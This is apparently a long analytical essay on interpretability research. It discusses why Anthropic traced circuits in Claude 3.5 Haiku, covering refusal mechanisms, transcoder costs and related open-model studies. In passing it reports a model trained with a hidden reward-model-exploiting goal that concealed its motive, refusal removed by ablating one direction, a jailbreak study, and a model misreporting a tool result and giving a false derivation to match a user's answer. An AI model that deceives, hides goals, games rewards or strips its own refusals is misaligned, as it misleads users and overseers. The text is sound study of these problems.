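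For Haiku, the evidence has to come mainly from interventions on the circuits in the case studies. Lindsey and colleagues labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to adjust their explanation to fit the results. They gave the most weight to changes in Haiku's output. In the rhyming study's largest such test, they inserted features for a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

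Other interventions worked less well. Haiku has features for unfamiliar names that, according to its graph, help make it decline questions. Activating them during a question about Michael Jordan did not make it decline. The researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get a clear effect, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

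## Safety training and production use as reasons

18L gave cleaner graphs than Haiku, but it had never been trained to act as an assistant. Haiku had, and it was also a commercial product. Most commercial chat models have had safety finetuning, the part of finetuning that trains an assistant to decline harmful requests. But a laboratory can finetune a model purely for an experiment, and a company can sell access to a model that it has only pretrained. An experimental model with good finetuning might have done as well as Haiku if the team chose Haiku for its finetuning, but not if the team wanted a model that customers used.

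### Which case studies need a finetuned assistant

Some of the ten case studies give Haiku plain text to continue, and others give it a dialogue in which it replies to a person. The format roughly indicates whether a study needed a finetuned model, but a better test is whether a model trained only to predict text could show the behaviour.

| Case study | Needs a finetuned assistant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
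| Multi-step recall | No | Continues a sentence about Dallas |
| Rhyme planning | No | Continues a couplet |
| Languages | No | Completes the same sentence in three languages |
| Addition | No | 18L can do it too |
| Medical diagnosis | Probably not | Uses knowledge found in medical text |
| Honesty of written reasoning | Partly | Finetuning may increase deference to the user |
| Invented answers | Yes | Finetuning teaches the model to admit ignorance |
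| Refusals | Yes | Finetuning teaches the model to decline |
| Jailbreak | Yes | There must be a refusal to get around |
| Hidden goal | Yes | Finetuning taught the model to pursue the goal |

The medical prompts are dialogues, but the person's message stops partway through a sentence about which symptom to ask about next. A pretrained model that knew enough medicine could finish that sentence. Whether 18L could do so depends much more on how much medicine it knew than on finetuning.

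It is less clear whether the study of written reasoning needed a finetuned model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a calculation that involved the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. In one version, the user says they worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku has to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the answer, and the graph shows it working backwards from the 4 to claim that the cosine is 0.8. A pretrained model could do the same, since it has read many worked solutions that lead to a known answer. But finetuning may make a model more likely to agree with the user. The researchers suspected that features for flattery might be involved, but their graphs could not show why Haiku paid attention to the suggested answer.

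Even the addition study has one part that depends on dialogue. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, but the graph for that sum showed the usual parallel paths instead. A model can misdescribe its arithmetic only if it answers questions about itself, though it needs no finetuning to do the arithmetic.

Only four of the ten studies clearly require a finetuned model, but those four include most of the work that directly concerns safety. The jailbreak study traces how Haiku began to comply with a harmful request before refusing.

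### Admitting ignorance about an unfamiliar name

Lindsey and colleagues invented a person called Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "pickleball", a reasonable guess for a text predictor because the name of a sport nearly always comes next. When asked in a dialogue which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find a record of any such sports figure. Haiku could supply both sides of this comparison because a finetuned model can still continue plain text, whereas 18L, which was not finetuned, could have supplied only the guess.

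In the dialogue, features related to sport push Haiku towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. These receive input directly from features that are active in almost any dialogue with an assistant, so Haiku declines by default, and something has to switch that default off before it can answer. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the default, and they too seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless other features suppress them.

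When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, allowing the model to answer "basketball". An ordinary attribution graph would not have shown this inhibition, because it includes only active features and the inhibited ones stay inactive. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing the two prompts and adding the "can't answer" features to the graph for the Jordan prompt by hand.

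Interventions supported most of this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin dialogue made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan dialogue sometimes made it produce words such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism may explain some errors that Haiku makes without any intervention. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though Haiku lacked the fact it needed. Haiku declined to answer once the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it declined without intervention.

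Researchers had already found parts of this mechanism in open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate familiar from unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs. They studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also put 100 questions about unfamiliar things to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer nearly every time, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often.

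The autoencoders were trained on the pretrained version of Gemma, using only pretraining text, yet their features controlled a behaviour that appears in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that finetuning reused an existing mechanism for recognising names. If so, 18L may well contain features for familiar and unfamiliar names, but without finetuning they would not lead to an apology. Lindsey and colleagues added an account of how such features connect to Haiku's decision to answer.

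### Recognising a harmful request

The main example in the refusal study is a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku will advertise either product alone but refuses to advertise them together, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. To refuse, Haiku has to make an inference as well as recognise a forbidden word. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the graph back from that word.

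They also wanted to know how refusal works across many requests, which a graph for one prompt cannot show. For this they used what Ameisen and colleagues call global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature affects another in general. The calculation starts with the fixed connection between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, given by how well what $s$ writes into the residual stream matches what $t$ reads from it:

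$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} W_{dec}^{s \to \ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

The sum covers the layers from that of $s$ up to the one before that of $t$. On its own this number is misleading. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large connection even if they are never active together, in which case the connection has no effect. The researchers therefore multiplied it by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active, averaged over many texts:

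$$V_{st}^{*} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

This correction removes many meaningless connections, but it depends heavily on which texts go into the average. It also handles inhibition badly and leaves out effects that pass through attention.

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general "harmful request" feature, worked backwards through these weights, and found features for many particular kinds of harm. These specific features were active mostly in ordinary text, such as a discussion of back doors in computer security. The "harmful request" features were active mostly in dialogues, on many kinds of improper request, and they fed into features that promote refusal. The researchers also traced graphs for 200 harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced Haiku's refusals. These fell into loose groups, so refusal seems to involve more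 than a single yes-or-no signal.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" hypothesizes that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that finetuning then combined them into a general concept of a harmful request. This is consistent with the paper's graphs, but it does not report a comparison of Haiku before and after finetuning, which would be the natural way to test the hypothesis.

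In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison with six pairs of open models, each a pretrained model and its chat version. They trained autoencoders on the pretrained models and then applied them to the chat versions, where the share of activity that the autoencoders failed to reproduce was only about 7 to 8 percentage points higher. So features from before finetuning can describe most of what the chat models represent, although different features are often active on the same text.

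For refusal, they studied the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In each version, they picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features on the chat version's list to approximate that version's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this approximation from the chat model, its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. When they built the approximation from the pretrained version's list instead, the share fell only to about 70%.

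This supports the idea that finetuning puts old features to new use. It does not show that finetuning adds nothing new, because the combined features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction. The part of the direction they leave unexplained, measured by squared length, is

$$1 - 0.51^2 \approx 0.74$$

or about three quarters. The general "harmful request" concept that Lindsey and colleagues describe could lie partly in that remainder.

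### How the transcoder's training data affects what it finds

The strongest evidence that safety training was a reason to use Haiku is a brief remark in the refusal study. Lindsey and colleagues report that dictionaries (the sets of features that transcoders or autoencoders learn) had "very few refusal features" when trained only on pretraining data. Haiku's transcoder, unlike 18L's, was also trained on finetuning data, so the team had the features it needed to study refusals in Haiku but apparently lacked them in 18L.

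But it is unclear from the remark which model these dictionaries described. If it was 18L, they may have contained few refusal features because the model had few. If it was Haiku, the model could refuse, and the dictionaries missed the features because their training data contained too few refusals.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues separated these two explanations in a small open model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, 2024). They trained four autoencoders, one for each combination of model version (pretrained or chat) and training data (general text or a large collection of chatbot conversations). They then tested how well each could reproduce the chat version's refusal direction.

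The autoencoder's training text mattered more than the model it was trained on. An autoencoder trained on the pretrained model with conversations did better than one trained on the chat model with general text. For the chat model, one feature learned from conversations reproduced the refusal direction about as well as 32 learned from general text. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too rare in general text for an autoencoder to use one of its limited features to represent them. They trained only one autoencoder of each kind, on one very small model, and call their results preliminary.

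If the same holds for Anthropic's models, the shortage of refusal features is due more to the dictionaries than to the models they describe. A transcoder trained on conversations might have found features for harmful requests even in 18L, but it could not have shown how an assistant uses those features after finetuning.

### A hidden goal found with pretraining text alone

The hidden-goal study shows that a transcoder trained without any finetuning data can sometimes reveal what finetuning has done. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had built a model that exploits biases in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during finetuning. They first trained it on invented documents that described such biases, then finetuned it to act on some of the biases. For example, it learned to put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. The model also began to act on biases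 from the documents that its finetuning had never rewarded, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Finetuning also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

Lindsey and colleagues trained this model's transcoder on pretraining text and the invented documents, but on no dialogues. One feature represented the biases as the documents described them. It was active in all 100 short dialogues tested, whatever their subject. It was active in only one of the same questions and statements without the dialogue format, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which makes sense because one of the biases concerned poems. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain versions.

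These features also influenced what the model wrote. In one example, suppressing them cut the probability of an added verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. In another, after answering a question about law schools, the model told the person to call the emergency services in 42% of sampled continuations and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. For the chocolate habit, which finetuning had rewarded directly, most of the influence came through other paths, but suppressing the features still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

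The two transcoders were trained on different text, which may explain the apparent conflict with the shortage of refusal features. The invented documents discussed reward-model biases at length, so the transcoder trained on them was likely to learn a feature for those biases. That feature could then become active in dialogues, a kind of text absent from the transcoder's training data. Ordinary pretraining text discusses weapons and fraud but seldom shows an assistant declining to help with them, so a transcoder trained on it would be expected to learn features for the dangers but few for refusal.

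The finding therefore weakens the case for including finetuning data in the transcoder's training, at least when pretraining text describes the behaviour of interest. The case for studying a finetuned model remains, because Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning tied the bias features to the assistant's role. That finetuning was meant to create a bad motive, so the study required a finetuned assistant but not one trained to be safe.

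### What safety training rules out

Safety training is a good but not absolute reason to prefer Haiku to 18L, because pretrained models sometimes refuse harmful requests too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the pretrained versions of three open models. The pretrained versions refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions.

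Two of the three models came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may have included chatbot refusals. The third, Meta's first LLaMA model, was trained on older text and still refused about half of the requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of its chat version, and some of the refusals the researchers induced in it were claims not to understand. Small changes to a prompt can also alter refusal rates considerably. 18L might therefore have refused some requests, but these refusals would have been a poor substitute for those of a trained assistant.

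Anthropic could also have finetuned 18L. The same teams trained both models, and basic finetuning can require little data. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to produce a competitive assistant. But the finetuned model would have been made for the experiment, with simpler safety training than a commercial model receives. Using Haiku avoided the finetuning and let the team study refusals that Anthropic had trained for real use. The need for safety training therefore rules out the original 18L for four of the case studies and makes a finetuned 18L less attractive.

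A larger Claude would have passed this test as easily as Haiku, since Anthropic trains all its commercial Claude models to refuse harmful requests.

Open chat models are also trained to refuse harmful requests. Before Haiku's release, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) studied refusal in 13 of them, with up to 72 billion parameters. It found that erasing one direction from a model's activations stopped the model from refusing.

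Later work on open models also examined what leads to a refusal. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which began as a two-week project, looked for early features that influence the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One prompt asked how to get a client to pay for a service, which the model readily explained. When the researchers activated a feature for scams, the model refused and warned about fraud. Features for sexual content and infectious disease had similar effects on two other prompts, and those refusals also mentioned the added concept. This resembles the pattern in Haiku, where features for specific kinds of harm feed into a general refusal, although the study tested only three handmade prompts.

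Researchers have continued to use open models for these questions. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before answering. In some of them, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ready-made autoencoders to separate features shared across categories of refusal from those specific to one category.

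Haiku declines to answer questions by default, but open models do not always work this way. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei found no particular feature for making things up, and suggests that it happens when the model attempts an answer by default and lacks the fact.

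The difference may come from finetuning, since developers teach their models to admit ignorance in different ways. If so, studying Qwen would have shown how a chat model handles questions it cannot answer, but would have been a poor guide to how Claude handles them. An interest in the effects of Anthropic's own safety training, though not in safety training generally, is a reason to prefer Haiku to an open chat model. That reason applies equally to a larger Claude.

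### What commercial use adds to finetuning

Commercial use adds little to what researchers can learn about a mechanism. The features that make Haiku decline a question about Michael Batkin would work the same way if Anthropic had never sold access to Haiku. Marks and colleagues built the hidden-goal model as a test subject, and studying it still led to one of the paper's clearest findings about safety.

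Commercial use makes the findings more relevant. When Haiku invents the title of a paper or misdescribes how it did arithmetic, customers may be getting the same errors, and an explanation could help Anthropic fix them. A commercial model also has to handle whatever people ask it, so its developer has a reason to train it more thoroughly than an experimental one. To explain why they may have had to intervene on representations of harm, earlier in the chain than the refusal itself, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku's safety training might be stronger than that of the models in previous studies. They offer no measurement of its strength. Even if it is stronger, that would be a result of how Anthropic prepared the model for customers, and a laboratory could train a model the same way without selling it.

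Haiku was also a practical choice. It was already finetuned, so the interpretability team did not have to ask anyone to make a suitable assistant. But the same was true of Anthropic's larger commercial models and of open chat models released by other companies.

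## The cost of tracing a larger Claude model

Cost is the most natural explanation for why the team didn't trace one of Anthropic's larger models, although nobody at Anthropic has given it in print as the reason. Those models also had plenty of capability and safety training, so neither explains the choice. The obvious candidate was the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic announced on the same day as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic hasn't published the dimensions of either model, but it has published enough about the method to estimate how the cost grows with model size.

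### How training cost grows with the model

By the reasoning already applied to 18L, a cross-layer transcoder with $F$ features in total, for a model with $L$ layers and a residual stream of width $d$, has about

$$P = Fd\left(1 + \frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

parameters, where $(L+1)/2$ is the average number of layers a feature writes to. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token: two to compute the output, and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training on $T$ tokens therefore takes about

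$$C = 6PT$$

operations.

We can check this formula on two Gemma 2 models, because their dimensions are public and Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train transcoders for them. They give the estimates in operations and in hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, assuming it runs at half its theoretical speed.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
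| Width | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Operations, by the formula | $4.0 \times 10^{20}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Operations, by the published estimate | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ |
| H100 hours, by the published estimate | 210 | 3,844 |

The formula's results are about 5% too high in both cases. Elsewhere, Ameisen and colleagues round down the number of layers a feature writes to, giving $L/2$. Doing the same here brings both results within 3% of theirs.

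A transcoder is much larger than the model it describes. The one for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as Gemma. But if the number of features stays the same, the transcoder grows more slowly than the model. The parameter count of a model with depth $L$ and width $d$ rises roughly with $Ld^2$, while the transcoder's rises roughly with $Ld$. Doubling both depth and width therefore gives the model about eight times as many parameters and the transcoder about four times as many.

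A larger model would need more features, and training features takes a lot of compute. The team increased the length of training almost in proportion to the number of features. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the parameters and nearly doubles the training tokens, so the compute rises almost with the square of the number of features.

### A worked example

Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, which is six times the features and 5.3 times the tokens in the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. If Haiku had the same depth and width as Gemma 2 9B, an assumption made only for illustration, training the transcoder would have taken 32 times as much compute, or about 123,000 H100 hours. The table compares this with two runs on a model twice as deep and twice as wide. The last column assumes a cluster of 1,000 H100s.

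| Illustrative run | Transcoder parameters | H100 hours | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's features and tokens, Gemma 2 9B's dimensions | 2.4 trillion | 123,000 | 5 |
| The same, with twice the depth and width | 9.4 trillion | 476,000 | 20 |
| The same again, with twice the features and tokens | 18.7 trillion | 1.9 million | 79 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, since Haiku may be half or twice as deep and wide as Gemma 2 9B. The ratios between the rows are more reliable, because they don't depend on Haiku's true size. A Claude model with eight times Haiku's parameters would have taken about four times as much compute to trace with the same number of features, and about 15 times as much with twice as many.

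The team also trained four smaller transcoders for Haiku, with 300,000, 1 million, 3 million and 10 million features. Because cost rises steeply with the number of features, these four together would have added only about an eighth to the cost of the largest transcoder. Failed runs, trials of different settings, and the separate transcoder for the version of Haiku with a hidden goal would have raised the total further.

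Moving from 18L to Haiku had already raised the compute needed to train a transcoder about 16-fold. Haiku's largest transcoder had three times as many features as 18L's and was trained on over five times as much text. This estimate leaves out any difference in the two models' depth and width.

### Memory, network traffic and storage

Counting operations understates the difficulty of training such a large transcoder, because its parameters also have to fit in memory. At two bytes each, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 4.8 terabytes, enough to fill 60 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times that much memory, because the chips also have to store information about how each parameter is changing. For the model with twice the depth and width, the transcoder's parameters alone would fill more than 230 chips.

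Those chips have to exchange data constantly. In Ameisen and colleagues' set-up, each chip holds some of the features and computes what they contribute to the predicted MLP outputs. The chips then add up their contributions, and each uses the total to adjust its own features. The contributions cover one layer at a time in a per-layer transcoder but every layer in a cross-layer transcoder, so a chip training the cross-layer kind sends and receives $L$ times as much data for the same amount of arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise anyone training a cross-layer transcoder to spend more time optimising the network between the chips. In a model twice as deep, each chip would have twice as much traffic, and if the network couldn't keep up, training would take longer than the table suggests.

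The team also ran the original model in advance and saved its activations to a distributed file system. For each token, a cross-layer transcoder needs the residual stream and the MLP output at every layer, or $2Ld$ numbers for a model with $L$ layers and width $d$. With Gemma 2 9B's dimensions, that is about 300,000 numbers, or 600 kilobytes at two bytes each. Saving all 16 billion tokens would take almost 10 petabytes, and doubling the depth and width would raise that to nearly 40.

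A team could reduce this by deleting activations as it used them. But Ameisen and colleagues shuffled their data token by token, which required a large stock of activations to draw from. They found that results were significantly worse without shuffling, though they suspect a partial shuffle would have worked just as well.

### Drawing and reading the graphs

Once a transcoder exists, producing a graph for a short prompt takes little compute. Most of it goes to backward passes through the original model, roughly one for each active feature. A 50-token prompt with 235 active features per token, the average for Haiku's largest transcoder, would require about 12,000 passes. For a model with 9 billion parameters, these would take about 20 seconds on one H100 running at half speed. A model eight times larger would need about three minutes.

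A 5,000-token transcript has 100 times as many active features as the short prompt, and each backward pass takes about 100 times as much computation, so the 20 seconds become about 60 hours. The team sometimes reduced this time by starting from the output and following only the most influential features. But the full time would matter for a larger Claude, since one of the main reasons to study a more capable model is to see how it handles long tasks.

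For short prompts, the few hours a person needs to read each graph are a much greater burden. Reading takes this long, according to Ameisen and colleagues, because even a pruned graph typically contains hundreds of features and thousands of edges. They add that the concept a researcher is interested in is usually spread over several features, each with many small inputs, so it is rarely possible to say briefly what activated a feature. One feature can also affect another along several paths at once, some strengthening it and others weakening it.

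The time it takes to read a graph depends on how many features are active, not directly on the size of the model. Haiku's transcoder had more than twice as many active features per token as 18L's. If a larger Claude continued that trend, each of its graphs would take longer to read. The researchers could have made the graphs simpler by penalising feature activity more heavily in training, but the transcoder would then have captured less of what the model did.

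### Whether cost was a good enough reason

The computing was affordable. At an assumed price of $3 per H100 hour, the run in the first row of the table would have cost about $370,000, and the one in the last row about $5.7 million. The second sum is large for a single research project, but a company that trains frontier models could have paid it if the result had been a high enough priority. Anthropic had already given its interpretability team the computing to study a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though for a much simpler task.

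The training code also did the arithmetic for all of Haiku's 30 million features, although on average only a few hundred are active on any token. Sparse kernels, which skip inactive features, could in principle cut the number of operations by a factor of up to $L/2$, where $L$ is the number of layers, according to Ameisen and colleagues. For a model with 42 layers, a 21-fold cut would reduce 123,000 H100 hours to about 6,000.

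The full saving may not have been achievable. Network traffic would probably have become the bottleneck, and the team's training method also adjusts inactive features, which sparse kernels would skip. Ameisen and colleagues think skipping them might not matter, but they hadn't tested this. They also describe a way of dividing the work between chips that would greatly reduce the traffic, but they hadn't built it. If the price of computing had been the only obstacle to tracing a larger Claude, the team would have had a strong incentive to try these ideas, so perhaps it was shorter of engineers' time than of chips.

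The computation required could still have influenced the choice by slowing the research down. The papers were published only five months after Haiku was announced. In that time, the team had to settle on a transcoder and carry out ten case studies, though it may have had access to Haiku before the public did. A five-day run leaves time to find a mistake and start again, whereas a 79-day run would have taken up half of those five months, and a bad choice of settings might have become apparent only near the end. A larger cluster would have shortened the run but left fewer chips for the rest of the company.

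The team could have stayed within Haiku's computing limit by accepting a worse transcoder. For a model twice as deep and wide, the same number of operations would have trained only about 15 million features, because the operations required rise roughly with the square of the number of features. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million, although the larger model presumably represents more concepts. Even Haiku's transcoder left almost twice the reconstruction error of 18L's. The larger model's graphs would have contained more error nodes, and the researchers would more often have been unable to trace the computation further.

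The most convincing argument from cost seems to be that, for the same money and effort, Anthropic would have obtained less complete graphs from a larger Claude. Even on 3.5 Haiku, the method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of prompts. A smaller model that the team could describe fairly well was therefore a better choice for a first demonstration. This argument fits the published figures, but it remains an inference.

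### Cheaper ways to build a graph

Per-layer transcoders were the best-established way to reduce computation. Each feature writes to only one layer, so the transcoders for all layers together have about $2Fd$ parameters. For a 42-layer model, that is about an eleventh as many as in a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features.

But per-layer transcoders need more features to do the same job, because they repeat concepts across layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for a fixed training budget, cross-layer transcoders did better on some measures and about equally well on the others. So switching to per-layer transcoders would not have given Anthropic the same quality for less money.

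That result may not hold for much deeper models. The published comparisons between cross-layer and per-layer transcoders are for 18L, where a cross-layer feature has about five times as many parameters as a per-layer one. The ratio rises to 11 for a model with 42 layers and 22 for one with 84. But deeper models may also repeat each concept more often, which would favour cross-layer transcoders, and the published results don't show which effect is larger. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which all features share one set of rules for converting their output at one layer into their output at another. This would remove most of the extra parameters, but they hadn't tried it.

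Raw neurons, which need no training, scored well below both kinds of transcoder in tests on 18L, but interest in them has since revived. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a small share of a model's neurons can account for a behaviour, and describes its tracing technique as efficient and scalable. If the technique works well on the largest models, most of the costs estimated here disappear, but the paper came too late to influence the choice of Haiku.

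Researchers can also reuse transcoders that others have trained. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced Hanna and Piotrowski's software library, whose graphs for Gemma 2 2B used transcoders from an earlier project, GemmaScope. No outside group could have trained transcoders for a Claude model, because its weights are private.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the time people spend reading the graphs. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups the parts of a circuit and has a language model propose a description of each group. A second model scores the descriptions. The paper argues that applying circuit tracing to more examples and larger models requires this kind of automation. When Ameisen and colleagues experimented with automatic grouping a year earlier, no method covered all the groupings they needed. They also generally found labels written by people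 more reliable than those from their automated system.

### Later work on larger Claude models

Anthropic's interpretability team continued to use Haiku after March 2025. In July, Kamath and colleagues tested their method for explaining attention patterns on Haiku, using some of the same prompts that the original graphs had failed to explain. They replaced the cross-layer transcoder with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer. These autoencoders need only about $2Fd$ parameters, as per-layer transcoders do, but the reasons they gave for the change were unrelated to compute.

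One reason was that information can travel between two transcoder features through many sequences of attention heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Having features at every layer breaks these sequences into single steps. The team had also tried two other solutions, but in both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs. A drawback of the autoencoders is that the effect of one feature on another through an MLP layer is no longer a simple product.

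The team could have trained the autoencoders for this method on a larger Claude. The method needed a new set of features anyway, so the money already spent on Haiku's transcoder was no reason to stay with Haiku. But keeping the same model let the team test explanations that had only been guesses in March, such as how Haiku picks the right option in a multiple-choice question.

The team was still building graphs for Haiku in August. In an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, the team used them to study what happens when instructions give the model a different character. When told it was a preschool student, Haiku said it didn't know the square root of 27 and asked to play with blocks. Without that instruction, it answered correctly.

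By February 2026, Anthropic was building attribution graphs for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests, describes using graphs to investigate particular transcripts. Anthropic publishes neither model's size, but Opus 4.6 is very probably larger, because Anthropic has used the name Opus for its largest models in each generation since Claude 3.

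In one investigation, a tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492 instead of 491. Opus reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so it might have been lying, but the graph supported a more innocent explanation for the answer itself. Opus had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and when it reported the result, it attended more to that calculation than to the tool's output. The deception features became active after it had given the number, so it may have recognised that its statement was misleading once it had made it.

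Another graph helped explain a behavior that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48, which the training process had wrongly rewarded as the correct answer. The researchers traced the response to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while Opus was processing the problem, which suggests that the model had memorized the wrong answer.

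Anthropic built these graphs from "weakly causal crosscoders" rather than cross-layer transcoders. These are in the same family as the crosscoders the team had tried on an 18-layer model. The system card doesn't give the number of features or the amount of training. If each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones, as "causal" suggests, a crosscoder has as many parameters per feature as a cross-layer transcoder and would take about as much compute to train. In that case, Anthropic traced a larger model despite the kind of compute requirements that might have deterred it a year earlier.

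So there was no fundamental obstacle to tracing a large Claude model. It may still have been impractical in early 2025, since by the time the team made these graphs it had almost a year more experience and may have had more computing power. The graphs also had a more modest purpose than those for Haiku. They helped explain individual transcripts in the system card, a long safety report that doesn't broadly survey how the model works.

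Much of the interpretability work on Opus 4.6 used tools that needed fewer resources than circuit tracing. Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, using a version of Opus from partway through finetuning. It found that the autoencoder also worked well on other versions, so it did not have to train a new one for each. Anthropic could then monitor features for concepts such as deception and distress across a fraction of all the transcripts from finetuning, which was far more text than anyone could study with graphs.

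Another tool, the activation oracle, is a copy of the model finetuned to describe in words what a set of activations represents. Anthropic used one to find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and Opus replied in Russian. The oracle's descriptions mentioned Russian from the first few words of the message. Five transcripts in five languages showed the same pattern, with Opus guessing at the user's native language long before it replied.

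An oracle or a single-layer autoencoder can reveal that a concept is present, but neither traces the steps that produced an answer. In the case of the misreported tool result, these tools had suggested deception, and researchers needed a graph to find where the number came from. That is a good reason to spend the extra resources on graphs of larger models, at least when a transcript looks worrying.

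Anthropic has kept using the less demanding tools for other large models. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, which RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists under April 2026, found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what the model writes. For Claude Mythos Preview, according to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic again trained an autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through. It then used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would alter the output, to identify the important features at that layer. This avoids the work of mapping how features at different layers affect one another.

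According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the important features in it. They can then use those features to monitor other transcripts or build an attribution graph. Anthropic calls the search "unwieldy" because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to grammar or particular words. For the long transcripts that newer models produce, the difficulty Anthropic emphasises is the amount of material to interpret, which a larger training budget would do little to reduce.

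## Access to weights and the case for an open model

Cost may explain why the team didn't trace a larger Claude, but it doesn't explain why they chose a Claude model over an open one. In March 2025, anyone could download open-weight models of many sizes. The GemmaScope project had published a set of per-layer transcoders for one of them, Gemma 2 2B, in 2024.

### What the method needs from a model

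Circuit tracing requires a model's weights, its activations at every layer on text similar to its training text, and the ability to change those activations partway through a run. A customer using a commercial model over the internet only sends text and gets text back.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets everything except the training text, which developers seldom release. None of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Public text seems to work well enough as a substitute for pretraining text. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained its GPT-2 Small transcoder on 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. The transcoder had an L0 of 79 and predicted the right token 59% of the time, which Goodfire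 describes as consistent with Anthropic's results.

Finetuning text is harder to replace. To trace refusals in someone else's chat model, the team would have had to use a public collection of chatbot conversations, as Kissane and colleagues did for their autoencoders. Those conversations would have differed from the ones used to train the model to refuse, though nobody has measured how much the difference would matter.

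Open models weren't especially weak at the time either. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic published the Haiku papers two months later.

### What only Anthropic had for Haiku

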